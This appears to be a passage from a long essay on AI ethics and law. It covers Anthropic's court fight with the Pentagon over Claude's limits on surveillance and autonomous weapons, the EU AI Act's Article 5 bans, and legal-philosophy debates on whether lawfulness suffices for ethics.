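| OpenAI controls its own technical safeguards. | OpenAI has not said enough about them for outsiders to judge, or shown that they may block a lawful use. |

The critics are not lawyers, and they had seen only the published parts of the contract, so other clauses could prove them wrong. The technical safeguards matter most. If they can block a lawful use, OpenAI has something close to the veto Hegseth objected to. If they can't, they may still catch mistakes and unlawful uses, but they add no limit beyond the law. Amodei told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo in the court record, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI.

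Anthropic's limits also had a weakness, because they existed only in the contract. Lin found that the company could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down the model once the military had it. This makes it hard to call the limits an operational veto. Anthropic had no such control, so it depended on officials to keep their word and might never have learned if they had broken it.

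### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws to exclude it. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures later that month, and on 27 August ruled for the company on almost every claim. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes that ruling in detail.

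| Issue | Lin, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Whether it covers Anthropic | No, because the company stated its limits openly | Yes, because its motives make no difference |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term |
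| Right to respond | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

Lin's main finding was that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had publicly accused it of arrogance. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal basis for telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the statute required, why milder measures would not work.

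Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were morally right. The government could not lawfully have retaliated against the company for its opinions even if they were foolish. She also did not decide whether the military may buy Americans' data or use autonomous weapons. She stressed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, so it can stop using Claude simply because it dislikes the terms.

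The appeals court did not judge the limits either. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to use old versions forever. They did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but the two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from much the same events. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the broader law also required deception or an intent to subvert.

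Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case, but the court had not decided by 20 November. Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 free of the wider boycott and one of the two designations, but the other still kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

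### The exception for autonomous weapons

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He did not argue that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones may prove critical to national defence. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the AI more reliable. Better engineering would therefore answer most of his objection.

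The legal commentator Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, suspected that the half of the dispute about fully autonomous weapons was almost entirely hypothetical. He wrote that the US military did not then use such weapons, and that it was unclear whether they would pass a legal review. A weapon too unreliable to tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful, so a clause permitting any lawful use would not permit it.

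The two sides could still disagree about who should judge whether the weapon is reliable. Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails, while the Pentagon knows more about combat and tests each version before using it. Normally a supplier can warn a customer about a product's limits and let the customer accept the risk, as a test pilot does. But the military can't accept a risk on behalf of the civilians its weapons might kill, so Anthropic had a reason to do more than warn the Pentagon.

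Amodei also wrote that weapons without proper oversight would lack the judgement of trained troops. Astral Codex Ten develops this into an objection that applies even to reliable weapons. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters or take part in a coup, and a leader who fears this has to be more careful. An army of machines that obeyed every order would remove this check, so making the machines more obedient would make the problem worse. Engineers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide which orders were unlawful, and the Pentagon would probably not want a supplier to do it.

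### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The exception for mass surveillance rests on a different argument. Amodei objected mainly to surveillance that works correctly. He thought that if such surveillance is legal, it is only because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. Anthropic also raised one technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

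Amodei's example is data that the government can buy. An agency generally needs a court's permission to watch a particular American, but he says it can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Critics of OpenAI's contract say the main enforceable exception covers certain kinds of phone location data, under a 2018 Supreme Court decision.

Suppose an agency buys several sets of records and gives them to an AI system, which combines them as follows:

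1. Location records from a weather app show a phone that spends every night at one house and every Friday at a mosque.
2. Property records give the name of the person who owns the house.
3. An advertising company's records for the same phone show visits to the websites of divorce lawyers.
4. Location records for other phones show who regularly spends the evening at the house.

Each record reveals fairly little, but together they suggest a named person's religion, marital problems and friends. A detective could have done the same work, but only for a few people. If one profile takes a working day and an analyst works 250 days a year, then profiling 250 million people would take

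250,000,000 / 250 = 1,000,000 years of work.

A guest post on Astral Codex Ten argues that the government could lawfully use AI to search data about its citizens and give each one a "presumed loyalty" score. If software could do this for ten cents a person, covering the whole country would cost $25 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a change in cost can matter as much as a change in the law.

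This work used to be too expensive, which gave people some protection and legislators less reason to forbid it. Similarly, a town may have no rule against lorries in its park because the gate is too narrow for them. If somebody widens the gate, it would be odd to say the town has decided to allow lorries.

Anyone who dislikes a lawful practice can use this argument to claim that the law will one day agree with them. The argument is stronger when the law already protects the same interest in similar cases, as it does here by requiring a court's permission to watch one person. But Congress knows that agencies buy data, and a defender of the practice can reply that its opponents, who Amodei notes come from both parties, have failed to get it banned. This reply is fair for the purchases but weaker for automatically profiling the whole population, which has only recently become practical.

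Congress could address much of the objection by requiring a warrant before an agency combines purchased records about an American. Investigators could still use AI to study a suspect. But if Congress instead voted, after a long debate, to let the government profile everyone, Amodei could no longer argue that the law had failed to catch up with AI. He would have to rely on his argument that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, because people may be afraid to organise against a government that can see whom they meet. Anthropic would then be rejecting a deliberate decision by elected legislators, which would be much harder to defend.

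The exception covers only Americans, and Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence. If profiling by the US government is wrong because people lose their privacy, a Canadian loses as much as an American does. The distinction makes more sense if the main danger is that a government will control its own voters.

Wittes also points out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in American surveillance law. Cameras that compare everyone at the Pentagon's door with pictures of known terrorists could count as mass surveillance, and so could a study of vaccination records. He suggests that Anthropic limit its exception to the covert gathering of data, and let Claude analyse whatever the government has lawfully obtained. This would be clearer, but it would leave a large gap, because an official could buy the records without Claude's help and then ask Claude to build the profiles.

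### The argument from democratic authority

The best argument for making the law the only limit is again that people disagree and a company has no special standing to decide for them. Voters can remove a president or a legislator who decides badly, and judges can stop officials who break the law. But a citizen who thinks Amodei's limits will get Americans killed can't vote him out. On this view, elected governments should decide whatever the law leaves open, and suppliers should not use their contracts to make those decisions for them.

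The appeals court took a similar position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary of War must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". The Secretary is also unelected, but he answers to an elected president.

Imagining a company with different politics makes the force of this argument easier to see. Suppose the head of a leading AI company opposes sending weapons to an ally that a neighbour has invaded, and forbids the military to plan the deliveries with the company's software. Many people who admire Anthropic's limits would be alarmed, even if this executive were as sincere as Amodei. If only a few companies made models good enough for military work and all of them set the same limit, voters could lose control of part of their country's defence policy without any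 change in the law.

The Pentagon also had more practical worries. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the limits, and found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in military operations. Still, a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an attack. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports linked the executive's questions to the capture of Venezuela's president in January, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

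### Gaps, secrecy and rules that officials can change

Congress has explicitly approved some kinds of surveillance. Wittes gives the example of Section 702, under which the government intercepts the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress has authorised that programme several times, so a supplier that refused to help with it would be opposing a decision by the legislature. An agency that builds profiles from purchased data has no such approval and relies instead on the absence of a ban.

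The executive can also write some of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. According to critics of OpenAI's contract, no Act of Congress deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that the weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time. If an "any lawful use" clause is not tied to the law as of a particular date, the Pentagon could therefore loosen the limits on how it uses a supplier's model without the supplier's further agreement.

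Secrecy makes it harder for voters and courts to hold officials to account. During the War on Terror, lawyers for President George W. Bush claimed that he could authorise the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. Some officials in his Justice Department threatened to resign. The programme later gained a basis in statute and came under the supervision of a special surveillance court. Voters could not object to the programme while they didn't know it existed, though a defender of the system could say that democracy worked because Congress eventually ended it.

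Officials may also use ordinary words in unusual ways. Astral Codex Ten reports that intelligence agencies say they are "collecting" data when they search a database, not when they add data to it. So a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected data on millions of Americans. A supplier that agrees to lawful collection may not know which activities that covers.

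These problems weaken the case for leaving everything to the law, but they don't show that a company would judge better. Anthropic also makes many decisions in private, and it has commercial reasons to please some customers and avoid offending others.

### Declining to help and stopping the government

Whether a use is right is a separate question from who may decide about it. Someone who thinks mass surveillance is justified can still defend Anthropic's freedom not to take part, while a person who finds it terrible may not want an AI company to have the power to prevent it. Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but doubted that the company had drawn its lines in the right place.

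Amodei accepted that the government decides what the military does, but he claimed the right to decide what Anthropic sells. A company can easily refuse a sale without controlling what the military does if the military can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI reached its agreement within hours. The American Institute of Architects' ban on members designing execution chambers likewise left the death penalty in place.

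A refusal becomes more like a veto when nobody else can do the work. If Claude were the only model that could protect hospitals from a cyberattack, Anthropic would have much less freedom to refuse, and the government would have a better reason to compel it. Congress passed the Defense Production Act partly to let the government obtain essential supplies. Neither court had to decide whether Hegseth could have used that Act to remove the two limits.

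A supplier also has little freedom to decline if the government can ruin it for doing so. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The estimate comes from a party to the lawsuit, but the government did not dispute that the measures would discourage others from speaking out. Bot Mutiny quotes Henderson's warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If suppliers sign out of fear, the public cannot learn from their signatures whether they think the military's uses of AI are safe or right.

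## The European guidelines and the AI Act: writing ethical limits into law

Anthropic's two limits bound only the customers who signed its contracts, whereas a law can bind every supplier and customer. If compliance isn't enough because the law doesn't prohibit some wrongs, legislators could prohibit them. The European Union has tried to do this, first with voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019 and then with the AI Act, which bans certain uses. If legislators could write every sound ethical limit into law, compliance might be enough.

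### From "ethical purpose" to lawful AI

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a group of 52 experts, who had nine months to write the guidelines. Their *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out in December and divided trustworthy AI into "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The draft defined "ethical purpose", the heading of its first chapter, as complying with fundamental rights and regulations and respecting core principles and values. This definition made legal compliance part of ethics and, despite the word "purpose", did not require anyone to justify a system's goal separately.

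The principle of beneficence, or "do good", was the closest thing to a test of the goal, since it required designers to improve people's wellbeing. The final guidelines of April 2019 dropped it and kept four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Dropping it made little difference, because the draft had listed "wealth maximization" as a way to do good, so almost any profitable product could have satisfied the principle.

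More than 500 people commented on the draft. Some complained that it confused law with ethics and might encourage companies to treat ethics as an alternative to regulation. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that a small legal team then went through the text to separate the two. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists the new "lawful" component as one of the main changes.

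The final guidelines from the European Commission's experts treat lawfulness as a separate component. They assume that people obey the law, and they give advice only about being ethical and robust. In a passage Smuha quotes, the experts explain that obeying the law is not enough because laws may lag behind technology, be out of step with ethical norms, or be badly suited to some issues. Legislators could address the first two problems by passing better laws, but even the best possible laws would leave out any issues that are unsuited to law.

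### The dispute over red lines

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, wanted the guidelines to name things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining these "red lines". They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people automatically by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document, and it doesn't appear in the final version.

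The change had begun by December 2018, when the public draft called these topics "critical concerns" and acknowledged that the members disagreed about how serious they were. The draft was also inconsistent, because it stated that governments should never systematically score citizens, but in its section on scoring it mostly called for openness, a legitimate purpose and, ideally, a chance to opt out.

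In slides from March, Metzinger (2019) complained that industry dominated the guidelines. He counted 23 companies and only four philosophers among the 52 members. Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. The lobbyist declined to comment.

Smuha's account makes industry look less powerful. The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, and no member published a dissent, though any of them could have. She adds that on the most controversial points, members often did not divide according to the interests they represented. Her examples are beneficence and the risks of human-level AI, so she doesn't contradict Metzinger about the red lines. Klöver and Fanta's report partly supports her, since it says two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi,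 threatened to leave if a passage on long-term risks stayed in. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, had also objected to that passage for lack of scientific evidence in a response to the draft, *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (Loi et al., 2019).

Metzinger exaggerated when he said that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. The final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. It also states that developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if they can find no acceptable trade-off. But an absolute principle is easier to evade than a red line, which bans a specific practice. A city that wants to score its residents can argue that its scheme respects their dignity, which would be no defense against a ban on scoring.

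Loi's response shows why a good red line is nevertheless hard to write. School marks and driving licences are ways of scoring citizens, and email depends on software that scores senders to catch spam. If everyone had a right to opt out of scoring, spammers could opt out too. The draft did not specify which kinds of scoring are wrong, as a usable ban must.

Despite his complaints, Metzinger called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with both the criticism and the praise. He had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

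### The bans in Article 5

The AI Act set several limits that the guidelines had not. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and the eight bans in its Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Banned practice | Nearest objection | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
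| Social scoring | Means and balance | The score must lead to bad treatment that is disproportionate, or in an unrelated part of life |
| Manipulation and deception | Means | The technique must seriously distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty | Means | The same test of distortion and harm applies |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Means | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
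| Scraping faces to build a recognition database | Means | The scraping must be untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Balance | Medical and safety uses are allowed |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation | Purpose | Labelling lawfully obtained data is allowed |
| Real-time identification by police in public places | Balance | Certain serious searches and threats are exempt |

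Some of these could go in more than one category. The ban on social scoring does not depend on a government's wish to make its citizens obedient, though people often think of social scoring as a bad purpose of that kind. A housing office would break the ban by using a score based on people's shopping habits to move someone down the waiting list. A school can still use a pupil's marks to decide whether the pupil is ready for the next year, which deals with much of Loi's worry. The ban also covers companies, an extension that Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) had suggested in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, their review of the Commission's original proposal.

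The AI Act bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality. Preventing crime is a good aim, but such predictions would lead police to treat someone as a suspect because of what similar people have done. Officers may still use software to help assess a person if they already have facts linking that person to a crime. Because the ban covers only predictions with no other basis, a police force might try to avoid it by adding a little other evidence.

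Among the AI Act's bans, the one on scraping faces is the closest to a moral constraint. It applies whether or not the scraping causes harm, and it makes no exception for good causes. A charity that indiscriminately scraped faces from the internet to build a database for finding trafficked children would break it, even if the charity found some of them.

The ban on inferring emotions depends more on the setting. A call centre may not use software to detect boredom in its workers' voices, but it may use the same software to detect anger in a customer's. Legislators doubted whether software can read emotions reliably, and they were also concerned about the power employers and schools have over people. More accurate software would address the first concern but not the second, because a worker would still be less free than a customer to end the call.

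The ban on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data would cover many uses of the face classifiers that guess who is gay or Uyghur. But its exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement is unclear. Read narrowly, the exception lets the police sort photographs they already hold, for example by hair colour, but a broad reading might let them do much of what the ban forbids everyone else to do.

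Legislators did much of the balancing for real-time identification in advance. Police may use it only to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to search for suspects in listed serious crimes. London's watchlists would be too broad because they can include suspected thieves. A country must pass its own law before police can use real-time identification for these purposes, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can begin without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Searching recorded footage later is not banned, although people can lose their anonymity that way too.

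These decisions strengthen the case for deferring to the law. The Commission proposed four bans in 2021, and the Parliament and national governments agreed on eight. Smuha and colleagues had asked for a ban on emotion recognition by the police and other public authorities with coercive powers, but legislators banned it only at work and in education. Because legislators considered the question, a critic who wants to stop the police using it now has to argue that they got it wrong.

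### What the bans leave out

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover autonomous weapons, which were on Metzinger's list. Unless another law prohibits it, an intelligence agency could also use a scoring system that would be illegal in a housing office. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the responsibility of each country, so the exclusion is little evidence of whether legislators thought such uses were acceptable.

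The AI Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Wang and Kosinski's study of sexual orientation would probably have qualified, though data protection law would still have applied to their use of people's photographs.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act covers systems sold or put into service in the EU, wherever their makers are based. It even covers a foreign recruitment system if a European company merely uses its results. But a European company that made a Uyghur alarm and sold it only to a police force in Asia would seem to escape the ban, although the alarm would be no less harmful there.

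Some systems fall outside the AI Act because of how they work. Hermanns and colleagues compare two systems that decide whether refugees get asylum. A refugee wrongly sent home is in the same danger whichever system made the decision. The Act applies if the software learned from data how to decide. But the researchers think it doesn't apply if the software follows rules that people wrote, however complex those rules are or however much harm they could do.

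Legislators also can't ban uses of AI they haven't thought of. The Commission wrote its proposal for systems with a limited number of purposes, such as choosing job applicants. Language models that could do many different tasks became popular in late 2022, and legislators had to add rules for them. The Commission must now review the list of bans every year, but changing it requires new legislation. Campaigners also want limits that reach beyond Europe. In July 2026, ahead of a UN meeting in Geneva, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* called for bans on AI uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

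### Duties for systems that the Act allows

Much of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, which it allows under conditions. These include many used in recruitment, education, lending, policing and asylum. Their makers have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records, explain the system to customers, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and security. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

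These duties mostly govern how people build and run a system, not whether they should use one. The risk management duty comes closest to that question because it covers risks to fundamental rights. But the maker decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. Smuha and colleagues criticised this discretion in the original proposal, and also questioned why the listed uses were acceptable at all.

Loi gives an example of a problem that better data would not solve. Suppose records from an online learning platform accurately show that women choose science subjects less often than men. A system that recommends science less often to women may predict their choices well, but people can reasonably object to it. Somebody still has to decide which inequalities a school should be willing to reinforce.

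The Act also requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe:

- how they will use the system, in line with its intended purpose
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- what harm it could do to them
- how people will oversee it
- what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

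The organisation then reports the results to a public authority. It has to describe how it will use the system, but it doesn't have to show that the aim justifies the intrusion or that no less intrusive method would work. The assessment itself doesn't require it to give up the plan, even if the likely harm is serious. The duty mainly applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and lenders and insurers that use AI for certain decisions about individuals. An ordinary employer that uses software to predict how long job applicants will stay would not have to do the assessment.

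Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, defends impact assessments as a structured way to balance rights. They can help, since an official who has to write down who might suffer may reconsider, and if the official goes ahead anyway, the authority will have a record. But listing the harms isn't enough to balance rights, because someone still has to judge how much the benefits matter.

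Legislators could require that as well. They could even forbid every seriously unethical use of AI, so that anybody who complied with the law would be acting acceptably by definition. But a company would then have to make a moral judgement before it could tell whether it was complying, and a judge would have to do the same before imposing a fine. A more precise rule would make compliance easier to determine, but would be more likely to miss some unethical uses.

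### Hard and soft ethics

Poe explains in *Going Beyond the Law or Back Again?* that Floridi, one of the academics who had threatened to leave the expert group, distinguishes between hard ethics, which creates or changes law, and soft ethics, which concerns what people should do "over and above" existing law. Campaigning for a ban on emotion recognition at work is hard ethics. The ban is aimed at biometric data such as faces and voices, so it may not cover guessing workers' moods from their emails, and an employer who decides not to do this is practising soft ethics.

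The guidelines cited Floridi's theory to explain why ethics goes beyond legal compliance. Soft ethics works well where the law is reasonable but incomplete, and less well where the law is bad, because it is not supposed to go against the law or try to change it. A Chinese company whose government contract requires Uyghur detection can't make the work ethical by taking extra measures. It would have to refuse the contract, and people who wanted to stop such contracts altogether would need hard ethics.

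Poe objects that going "beyond" the law can mean going in different directions. Judges who decide fundamental rights cases often have to balance one right against another. With police cameras, going beyond the law on privacy would mean scanning fewer people, but going beyond the duty to protect life might mean scanning more. Telling the police to do more than the law requires doesn't help them choose between the two.

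Poe also thinks EU policy confused the two kinds of ethics. In 2020 the European Parliament wanted the law to make ethical principles mandatory for high-risk systems, but it also called for separate certificates of ethical compliance. If a principle is legally binding, complying with it is already a legal matter. Writing about the proposed Act, he asked whether companies would need a separate ethical analysis to comply. The final Act largely avoids this problem. It mentions the guidelines' principles in its introduction and encourages voluntary codes, but companies comply by meeting the duties it lists.

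Moraes objects instead that ethics has no means of enforcement, no authority to end a dispute, and no settled method for weighing values such as privacy and fairness against each other. These are good reasons to want laws, but ending a dispute in court doesn't prove that the losing side was morally wrong. The proportionality test also sets out the questions for judges to ask, but not how much privacy an arrest is worth.

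### Ethics washing and empty compliance

Metzinger accused companies and governments of ethics washing, by which he meant organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, lists related tactics that Floridi identified, such as ethics shopping, in which a company picks the principles that justify what it already does. Freiman also quotes a 2020 complaint by Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, that its few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

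There is some evidence that the guidelines delayed regulation. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing laws in November 2018 because it feared it wouldn't finish the guidelines in time. The first bans came almost six years after the guidelines were published. But in June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU consider binding rules on its "critical concerns", and the Commission's incoming president promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days. The guidelines clearly didn't prevent a law, but nobody can know whether one would have come sooner without them.

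The Act also reflects Metzinger's list better than the guidelines did. It restricts social scoring and police use of face recognition, and its transparency rules generally require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. The only item it leaves out entirely is autonomous weapons. If the companies in the expert group hoped that voluntary principles would protect them from binding rules, they were largely wrong.

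The opposite worry is that people will obey binding rules and stop thinking about ethics. Moraes discusses cookie banners, which websites use to ask for consent to collect data. Many have deceptive designs that lead people to accept more tracking than they need or know about. Some of these designs are illegal, and regulators have published advice on better ones. But even on a lawful banner, a click shows only that the company asked someone for consent, not that it had a good reason to track them across the internet.

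The expert group's draft guidelines warned that trustworthy AI was "not about ticking boxes", but in July 2020 the group published a self-assessment checklist. A checklist can remind an engineer to ask about people she had forgotten, but it can also give her manager a reason to stop the discussion once every box is ticked.

Ethics washing is probably the more serious problem when there is no binding law, because people who are harmed can't sue a company for breaking a voluntary promise. It matters less for the uses that Article 5 bans, since publishing a list of principles won't save a company from a fine. For uses the law allows, empty compliance is the bigger risk. A bank's call centre may be allowed to analyse customers' voices for signs of distress, but its managers still have to decide whether to do so when someone calls to close a dead parent's account.

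## Theories of why law and reliability fall short

A bank that wants software to detect distress in its customers' voices can ask a lawyer whether this is legal and an engineer whether it works. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about how far legality settles whether something is ethical, and researchers on trustworthy AI have more recently raised the same question about reliability. Under most of these theories, a system can be lawful and reliable but still unethical, though the theories disagree about why.

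### What the law is and what it ought to be

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic defence of separating the question of whether a rule is law from the question of whether it is good. He took the idea from the English reformers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, who held that a rule can be law however bad it is, and that being good isn't enough to make a rule law. A constitution can still make moral principles part of the law by expressly including them.

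Bentham worried about two opposite mistakes. An anarchist thinks that a rule ought not to be the law, concludes that it isn't, and ignores it. A reactionary thinks that because a rule is the law, it must be what the law ought to be. The strong form of the sufficiency claim closely resembles the reactionary's mistake, since people who hold it think that if the law allows something, there is no further ethical question to ask.

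After the Second World War, the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch came to believe that separating law from morality had made lawyers too obedient to the Nazis. He concluded that a statute that violates basic principles of humanity is not law at all. Hart tested this view on a case from Germany. In 1944 a woman who wanted to get rid of her husband told the authorities that he had insulted Hitler while on leave from the army. She had no legal duty to report him. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him to the front instead. In 1949 she was tried for unlawfully depriving him of his freedom, and argued that his imprisonment had been legal. By Hart's account, the court convicted her because the Nazi statute offended the conscience of all decent people.

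The woman's act was apparently lawful at the time, her information was accurate, and it had the effect she wanted. Hart thought her act outrageously immoral, but he would rather have let her go free, or punished her under an openly retrospective law, than pretend the statute had never been law. He argued that people can easily understand the criticism that a law is "too evil to be obeyed", while the claim that it isn't a law draws them into a philosophical dispute.

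Someone who holds the strong form of the sufficiency claim could use Radbruch's view to explain what would be wrong with legalised mulching. They could say that a statute allowing it would not be law, so the company would not be complying with the law. But nobody could then establish compliance without first making a moral judgement, which is also the drawback of a law against everything seriously unethical. Radbruch's view also applies only to extreme injustice, so it would not help with a law that lets employers reject people because of a forecast.

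In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller replied that Hart had not explained why anyone should be loyal to the law. Fuller thought that law deserves loyalty only if it is a real human achievement, with an internal "morality of order", and he doubted that enough of this had survived under the Nazis. He also believed, though he admitted it might seem naive, that goodness has more affinity with coherence than evil does. If so, officials will generally make better decisions when they have to explain them. He observed that even very bad regimes hesitate to write cruelty into their laws.

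The unpublished Chinese draft standard on Uyghur faces gives Fuller's argument some support, but any hesitation about publishing it did little to protect Uyghurs. The argument works better as a case for impact assessments.

Later positivists have conceded part of Fuller's case. Green (2008) argues in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals* that law and morality have necessary connections, but one he identifies is that law is by its nature "morally fallible". Hart and his critics dispute whether an evil statute is law, but none of them thinks that a lawful act must be right, so their disagreement gives little support to the strong form of the sufficiency claim.

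### Why good legislators leave some wrongs alone

Bad laws can't be the whole explanation, because many of the disputed systems operate in countries with fairly good laws. Even wise legislators who wanted only to prevent wrongs would have reasons to permit some of them.

One is the cost of enforcement. Suppose a ban would prevent *n* wrongs that each do an amount of harm *h*. It would also cost *E* to enforce, and inspectors would wrongly accuse *m* innocent people, at a cost of *k* each. Judged by its results, the ban is worthwhile only if

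*n* × *h* > *E* + *m* × *k*.

When a companion app keeps someone talking for an extra 80 seconds, the harm, *h*, is tiny. Inspectors might have to read people's intimate conversations to catch the worst offenders, which would be a further drawback.

Cheaper enforcement would not solve the problem. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators write laws expecting only partial enforcement, so perfect compliance can be undesirable. For example, a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit could get a passenger who was bleeding to death to hospital too late.

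Legislators also have to write general rules in terms that officials can check. Suppose 100 employers use software to forecast how long applicants will stay, and ten use it cruelly in ways an inspector can't detect. Legislators can either ban the software, which deprives the other 90 of a useful tool, or allow it, which lets the ten carry on. Judges can fill some gaps when they apply a rule, but Hart thought laws are "incurably incomplete".

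Some questions divide people so deeply that legislators may reasonably choose not to settle them by law. One widow may find comfort in a chatbot that imitates her dead husband, while another may consider it a desecration. A law that settled the question would force one of them to live by the other's morality, though one of them may be mistaken.

Finally, legislators may think that a choice is wrong but that nobody should interfere with it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1981 that people can have a right to do wrong. *Rights to Do Wrong*, class notes from Pomona College, resolves the apparent contradiction by distinguishing two kinds of right. A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. They have a claim-right if other people owe them a duty, such as a duty not to interfere. A man who votes against a candidate because he dislikes her accent acts wrongly,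 so he has no moral liberty to do it, but he still has a claim-right that nobody stop him.

Pomona College's outline of the article separates this point from Waldron's stronger claim that the nature of rights requires such protection. If a right to choose covered only correct choices, it would leave people very little to decide. The outline adds that a right choice loses some of its value when the wrong one is impossible. *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disagrees, because some permitted choices are morally better than others. Someone deciding whether to give a tenth or half of their income to charity is making a moral choice even if neither option is wrong. That article attributes the intuition behind Waldron's view to a principle of caution. If caution is the only basis for the protection, it should weaken when an act is plainly wrong.

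Waldron's argument is most convincing for choices about a person's own life. A man who has a chatbot write his letters to his dying mother may be doing wrong, but the police should leave him alone. The argument is much weaker when the police scan a crowd or a company ranks job applicants, because both are exercising power over other people.

These reasons affect how much we can infer from a practice's legality. If legislators permit a practice only because a ban would be too expensive to enforce, its legality is no evidence that it is right. If they permit it out of respect for liberty, they have decided only that nobody should interfere. The man with the letters can't answer his sister's criticism by saying he has broken no law.

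### What a reliable system is good for

Companies and governments publish lists of the features of trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and explainability, often without saying what the features have in common. One answer is a function-based account of trustworthiness, on which an AI system is trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to meet the obligations that come from its functions. How strong the disposition must be depends on the context.

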